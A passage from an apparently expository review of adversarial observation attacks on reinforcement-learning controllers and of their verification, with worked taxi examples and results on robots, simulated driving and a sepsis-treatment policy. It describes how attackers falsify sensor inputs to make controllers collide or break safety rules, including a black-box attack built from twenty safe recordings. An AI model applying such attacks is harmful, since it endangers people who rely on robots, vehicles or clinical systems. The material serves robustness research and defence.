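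Andam and colleagues tested several trained policies per method and reported figures for the one that held up best under attack. They also left out the best and worst quarters of the runs when averaging, so a robot that falls over in a fifth of its runs could score almost as well as one that never falls. For RaC-Radial on Walker2d, the standard deviation under the most damaging attack was 1,333, so some runs probably scored far below the reported 4,644.

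## 2024 to 2026: policies too large to enumerate and environments without a model

Exact analysis is not feasible for a walking robot, which has too many states, or for a city street, which has no correct model. But the policy is still a network with known weights, so a program can prove statements about its decisions without a model of the environment.

### The unsafe share of the inputs

A neural-network verifier determines whether any observation in a given range makes the network commit a specified mistake, such as moving the robot towards an obstacle that its sensor reports. If none does, the verifier proves this for the whole range, including the infinitely many fractional values that nobody could test one at a time. When it finds one that does, it returns it as an example, but this does not show how common such observations are.

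In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the Adversarial Rate, the percentage of an input range in which the policy makes a given mistake. Their tool, ProVe, computes an interval that is certain to contain the network's output and splits the input range whenever this interval is inconclusive.

For example, the invented taxi policy from earlier sections computes u = 0.8·f − 0.4·d − 1.2 from the fuel f and the distance d, and heads for the passenger only if u is positive. With three units of fuel and the passenger four cells away, heading there would be a mistake. If the readings can be fractions and ε = 1, the policy may observe any fuel level from 2 to 4 and any distance from 3 to 5.

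1. Over this whole square, u ranges from −1.6 to 0.8, so the taxi may do either.
2. The program halves the square at a fuel level of 3. In the half with less fuel, u never exceeds 0, so that half is safe.
3. In the other half, u still ranges from −0.8 to 0.8. The program keeps halving the pieces until each is clearly safe, clearly unsafe or smaller than a set size.
4. It adds up the unsafe pieces. They fill a triangle that covers a quarter of the square, so the Adversarial Rate is 25%.

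Random noise spread evenly over the square would cause the mistake a quarter of the time, but an attacker who knows where the triangle is can cause it every time. Any error rate above zero under random noise may therefore be enough for an attack.

In a deep network, the computed intervals are wider than the true ones, because the calculation treats neurons that depend on the same input as if they varied independently. For x − x, with x between 0 and 1, it gives a range from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. Smaller pieces reduce this error but take more computation. Measuring the unsafe share exactly is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Corsi and colleagues therefore began with an approximate method and used a formal verifier to check rates below about 1%, where the approximation is unreliable.

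### Collisions that ordinary tests missed

One of their two environments, Jumping World, is a grid with randomly placed obstacles. Four sensors correctly detect whether there is an obstacle in each direction. The agent also observes the target's coordinates and its own, but its own have a random error of up to half a cell on each axis. The mistake is to move towards a detected obstacle, which is wrong whatever the coordinates are.

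Five snapshots from each of five training runs gave 25 policies. Each was tested for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions, and none collided. The verifier still found unsafe inputs for all five training runs, at rates between 0.05% and 0.09%. Agents that started near these inputs collided 1.1% to 2.1% of the time.

The ordinary tests probably found nothing partly because the agent seldom reaches the unsafe inputs on its own. Rarity alone does not fully explain the result, since at a rate of 0.05%, 120,000 actions spread evenly over the inputs would include about 60 mistakes. Seldom reaching the unsafe inputs does not protect the agent from an attacker who chooses what it observes.

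In the second environment, a simulated robot navigates without a map. It observes 15 distances from a laser scanner, as well as the direction and distance of its target. The verifier checked a limited set of safety rules, so a rate of zero would not rule out every collision. The table shows the results, in per cent, for five networks trained with PPO.

| Network | Adversarial Rate | Collisions in ordinary tests | Collisions near the unsafe inputs |
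|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 19 |

The unsafe inputs probably do not lie in places where any robot would collide more often. When the other four networks started near the unsafe inputs of network 0, they collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as in ordinary tests.

The same test shows that the unsafe inputs differ from network to network. It does not show that an attack planned on network 0 would fail against the other networks, because they merely started near places where network 0 had failed. The result therefore does not contradict the experiments of 2017, in which falsifications designed to push one network towards an error often fooled another.

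The rate also does not reliably indicate danger. Among the five networks in the table, collisions near the unsafe inputs did not increase with the rate. Among four networks trained with another algorithm, TD3, collisions rose from 12% to 34% as the rate rose from 1.0% to 6.5%.

Larger networks had higher rates. In Jumping World, the average rate rose from 0.09% for two layers of 32 neurons to 0.20% for six layers of 256, and for the robot from 1.7% to 4.6%. Corsi and colleagues suggest preferring small networks where safety matters, though each average covers only four networks. They found no consistent effect of the activation function, the formula that each neuron applies to its input.

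The unsafe regions also moved during training, even between snapshots only 20 updates apart. A developer who retrains a policy on the inputs where it fails may therefore create new failures elsewhere. Something similar may have happened to the taxi policy that Gross and colleagues retrained in 2022.

### Safe steps and unsafe runs

In Jumping World, the agent always lands in the cell it chooses and its sensors report every neighbouring obstacle, so a policy with a rate of zero could never collide. In most environments, checking single decisions does not show what will happen over a whole run. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls checking single decisions step-wise verification and checking whole runs multi-step verification.

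One reason for the difference is that small errors can add up. Suppose a verifier proves that false observations can push a car at most two centimetres sideways in one step. If the attacker also hides the car's true position, so that the policy doesn't correct its course, the car may be a metre off after 50 steps, even though every step stayed within the limit.

Another reason is that often no single action is the mistake. A taxi with four units of fuel can safely drive to the next passenger, and driving on to the destination may also be safe, but after both trips the taxi may not have enough fuel to reach the station. A step-wise check needs a list of forbidden actions, so it can miss a danger that comes from the sequence.

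Step-wise checks can also report dangers that never arise. In the earlier five-position example, the policy moves the wrong way when it observes position 4. Without an attack, this is harmless because the agent is then already in the pit, but a verifier would still report it.

Step-wise proofs cover a whole run in one case, when no permitted falsification changes the action in any state the policy can reach without an attack. The attacker then has no effect. Zhang and colleagues obtained proofs of this kind for Pong in 2020, but only for the screens in their test runs.

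Multi-step verification needs some description of the environment. One method computes a set that contains all possible next states, then a set that contains every state reachable from those, and so on. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess grows with every step, which soon makes long runs appear unsafe even when they are safe.

Another approach, from control theory, uses a control barrier function, which assigns each state a number that stays above zero as long as the system is safe. A controller changes or rejects any action that would let the number fall below zero. This can guarantee safety for runs of any length, but it requires a suitable function, and if a network learns the function from data, that network needs verification too. Under an observation attack, the controller would also need access to the true state. If it reads the same sensors as the policy, the attacker may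 corrupt the inputs to both.

Marzari and colleagues report how long several tools take to find a policy's unsafe inputs. For a network that helps aircraft avoid each other, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5% of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06%. RF-ProVe suits a developer who wants a quick estimate of the region's size, but it cannot rule out an attack, because the attacker may need only one input from the 9.5% it missed.

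The survey found no standard benchmarks for comparing multi-step methods. It also notes that, over long runs, worst-case methods either miss rare events or greatly overestimate them.

Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because their actions depend on both the current observation and an internal state built up from earlier ones. A verifier that checks every internal state within some range will check many that no real sequence of observations could produce, so it may report failures that cannot happen.

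### An attacker with twenty recordings

An attacker can also work without a model of the environment. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has no access to the policy's weights or gradients, cannot query the policy in advance and does not know its exact safety rules. The attacker has recordings of 20 runs in which a controller does its job safely.

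The attacker must also be able to practise beforehand in an environment with the same task. During the attack, he must be able to read every observation and change each of its features by up to ε. From the recordings and his practice runs, he learns which situations a safe controller avoids, and he uses a substitute policy to choose false observations that lead towards them.

Four of the five tasks come from the safe reinforcement learning benchmark that Liu and colleagues used in 2022, and they also released the attacked policies. The fifth is a simulated road called MetaDrive. The cost is the number of steps in which the vehicle breaks a safety rule, out of at most 300 per run, or 1,001 in MetaDrive. The table shows the average over 50 runs at the largest bound reported for each task.

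| Task | ε | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |
| Car-Circle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| Car-Run | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| Drone-Run | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |

In the two Run tasks, the vehicles broke the rules in about 85% of the available steps. The reward under attack rose from 829 to 964 on Drone-Run as the bound grew, and hardly changed in MetaDrive. As in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the reward therefore did not reveal the violations.

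The attack depends heavily on a large bound. At ε = 0.05, it reached a cost of 1.88 on Car-Run, while the 2022 attacks reached 184 on the same task with the same bound. The gap is very large, although the two studies may differ in the policies and the length of the runs. The attack did more damage than random falsifications in 12 of 15 combinations of task and bound. In seven of those 12, it also did more damage than two attacks that used the victim's own estimates of reward and cost. On Drone-Run at ε = 0.10, however, random noise caused about twice as much cost as the attack.

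Average cost can also hide an increase in danger. On Drone-Circle, larger bounds ended up to 94% of the drone's runs early, which left fewer steps to break a rule. Total cost fell at these bounds, but the share of steps with a violation rose from 9% at the smallest bound to 26% at the largest.

Withholding recordings of the deployed controller offers little protection. In 33 comparisons, Fan and colleagues replaced the victim's own recordings with those of another safe policy for the same task, and the median cost was 1.03 times the original. Adding noise or random behaviour to the released recordings did not reliably help either, and on Drone-Run it sometimes made the attack several times more harmful.

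The best defence was a training penalty of the kind Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. At ε = 0.10, one version reduced the cost incurred under attack from 96.8 to 0.8 on Car-Circle and from 65.6 to 0 on Drone-Run. However, the protected policy on Drone-Run earned a reward of only 553 without attack, compared with 1,137 for the unprotected policy. Training against particular attacks was less reliable, and on Drone-Run it produced policies that were easier to attack than the unprotected one.

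The researchers also tried the attack on a small robot car on an indoor track. The car left the track in 17 of 19 attempts, compared with none of five under random noise and none of 20 without an attack. The car's policy receives 130 numbers, 128 of which a separate network computes from the camera image. The attack changed these numbers by up to 0.1 each, so an attacker would need access to the car's software. The researchers did not test whether placing objects in front of the camera could have the same effect.

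### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Researchers also use attacks to train more robust policies, but a fixed bound on attack strength causes problems. An agent on open ground may cope with almost useless observations, while on a narrow bridge a small error can be fatal. An attack that is strong everywhere stops the agent from ever crossing the bridge, so it learns nothing, while one that is weak everywhere makes most of the training too easy. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) choose the strength separately in each state.

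Let V(s) be the most reward an agent can still earn from state s without an attack, and let W(s) be the most it can earn under the strongest attack, if it has adapted to that attack. The user chooses a share ρ between 0 and 1. An attack is acceptable in s if an agent that has adapted to it can still earn at least

W(s) + ρ·(V(s) − W(s))

If V is 100, W is 20 and ρ is 0.6, the attack must leave at least 68 within reach. On the bridge, only a weak attack meets this condition. On open ground, a much stronger one does. (Schott and colleagues write α for this share, which has nothing to do with the tolerance α in the definition of robustness.)

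The share also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, training makes the agent prefer a safer route if the route's gain in the worst case is more than ρ/(1 − ρ) times its loss without an attack. With ρ = 0.6, this threshold is 1.5 times the loss.

Nobody knows V and W for a walking robot, and W would often be hard to compute even in a small model, because it requires the best policy for an agent with false observations. The method therefore replaces them with estimates, which a network learns from experience:

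1. The network estimates the future reward of a slightly older copy of the policy for any given attack strength.
2. In each state, the program considers 40 strengths, each three quarters of the one before, and picks the largest that keeps the estimate above the threshold.
3. It then draws the actual strength at random, so that most attacks stay below this limit and a few exceed it. The network needs these exceptions to learn what stronger attacks do.

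Strength here means the Euclidean length of the whole change, so these bounds cannot be compared with ε. An existing gradient method chooses the direction of the change.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. Policies trained at a single attack strength did well against that strength and worse against others. Drawing the strength at random from a fixed range gave more even results. Policies trained with the new method at ρ = 0.6 earned more reward than both groups at every attack strength compared, and more than the policies trained at random strengths when there was no attack. However, the threshold's reliability depends on the learned estimates, and results from one robot are limited evidence for a general training method.

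### What a test can establish

Nearly every environment in which someone has trained a policy can be simulated. *Gimitest* lets developers run their own code before and after every step and every restart of a simulation. This code can set the starting state, change physical constants such as gravity, falsify what the policy observes and record what happens. The tool also works with several agents, whether they act in turn or all at once.

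In one example, the developers tested a policy that lands a spacecraft on the Moon. They used three search methods to look for initial pushes that would make the craft crash. All three found some, but random testing mostly found pushes down and to the right, while the other two methods found separate clusters. Using only one method would have given the developers a misleading picture of where the policy is weak.

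In another test, the policy has to drive a car out of a valley by building up momentum. The test applies FGSM after every action and marks the states in which the false observation changes the policy's choice. Most of these states lie near the start or where the car gathers speed. The published results show where the attack changes single decisions, but not how often the attacked car fails to reach the top.

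To test a policy that balances a pole on a cart, the developers used a method that needs no independent definition of a correct result. If the policy succeeds from a difficult starting position, it should also succeed from an easier one, where the pole is closer to upright. They found more than 100 cases in which it did not.

A test that finds no failures still puts a statistical upper limit on their probability. If runs are independent and each has probability p of a collision, the probability of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 and p = 0.01, this is about 0.05, so 300 runs without a collision give 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a collision.

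This limit applies only to the conditions of the runs. If the policy was attacked with FGSM in those runs, the limit does not cover a better attack with the same ε, however many runs there are.

### Policies that choose at random

Exact methods have continued to develop for environments with a finite model. Early versions of COOL-MC assumed that the policy always chooses the same action in the same state. A 2024 extension also covers policies that assign a probability to each action, such as those trained with PPO. For these policies, the induced chain averages the transition probabilities over the actions, as the attacker's MDP of Zhang and colleagues does.

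The simplified taxi shows the effect. With three units of fuel and a passenger four cells away, its score u is −0.4, which gives "passenger" a probability of 0.40. If the taxi draws its action at random with these probabilities, the equation for running dry is

x₀ = 0.5·x₀ + 0.60·0.1 + 0.40·0.3

and x₀ is 0.36. A false fuel reading of four units raises the probability of "passenger" to 0.60 and x₀ to 0.44. The deterministic taxi went from 0.2 to 0.6 under the same attack. Choosing at random made this taxi worse without an attack and better under it.

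A policy that samples its actions makes the calculation larger. Its network usually gives every action at least a tiny probability, so the chain contains every state that any sequence of actions can reach, and fixing the policy does little to reduce the calculation. The worst case is also harder to compute, because nearly every false observation produces slightly different action probabilities. The attacker may therefore have as many options in a state as there are permitted observations, instead of at most one per action.

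### Checking a treatment for sepsis

In 2026 Gross applied COOL-MC to bridge repairs, stocks of blood platelets and the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), the model comes from about 17,000 patient records. It has 717 states, most of which stand for groups of patients in a similar condition. Each of its 25 actions pairs one of five doses of fluid with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy observes 47 features, such as age, blood values and recent doses.

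The full MDP has 112,821 transitions, few enough for Storm to handle. In the model, a patient survives with probability 0.875 under the best possible policy and 0.633 under the worst. Under any policy, at least 44% of patients reach a state of severe organ dysfunction.

Gross trained a network to imitate the optimal policy and then continued the training with a safeguard that replaced every suboptimal action. The finished policy reaches the optimum of 0.875. Fixing the policy left all 717 states in the resulting chain but reduced the transitions by two thirds, to 35,045.

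One of the study's four stages comes close to attacking the policy's observations, though none does. To find out which features matter, Gross removed one feature at a time by setting its first-layer weights to zero, then rebuilt the chain and recomputed the probability of survival. This has the same effect on the network as observing a zero for that feature in every state. The calculation is therefore the same as for property impact, except that it sets the observed feature to zero instead of taking an FGSM step and doesn't bound the change.

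The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours had by far the largest effect of any feature. A second method, which shuffles the values of a feature between states and counts how often the action changes, ranked the same feature first in 93.4% of states. The policy apparently continues or adjusts the last dose more than it responds to the patient's condition. Its perfect score does not reveal this, because the recorded dose is always correct in the model. If someone falsified the dosing record or made a mistake in it, the policy might choose much worse treatments.

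An attacker who alters observations can only change which of the 25 treatments the policy chooses. According to the published figures, the worst choice in every state still gives a survival probability of 0.633, so no such attack, however large its changes to the observations, can lower the survival probability in this model by more than about 24 percentage points. The study does not address how much of this drop an attacker could cause with small changes.

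A neural-network verifier and a model checker could answer it together. The clinical features are not whole numbers, so a program cannot try every false observation. But a verifier could determine, for each state and treatment, whether any observation within the bound makes the network choose that treatment. With 717 states and 25 treatments, this would take about 18,000 checks. Storm could then use the attacker's options in every state to compute the lowest survival probability the attacker can cause. The amount of computation would depend mainly on the verifier, because the network has four layers of 512 neurons, which makes it larger than any network in Corsi and colleagues' comparison of network sizes, except perhaps the largest.

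Formal work on attacks is scarce even where the models are small. In its overview of earlier research, *Gimitest* names two formal analyses of attacks on policies. They are the conference version of the property impact paper and the study of denoisers for teams of agents, both published by Gross and colleagues in 2023. The results for sepsis, like those for any application, depend on the data behind the model. The patients' records date from 2001 to 2012, and the model's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.
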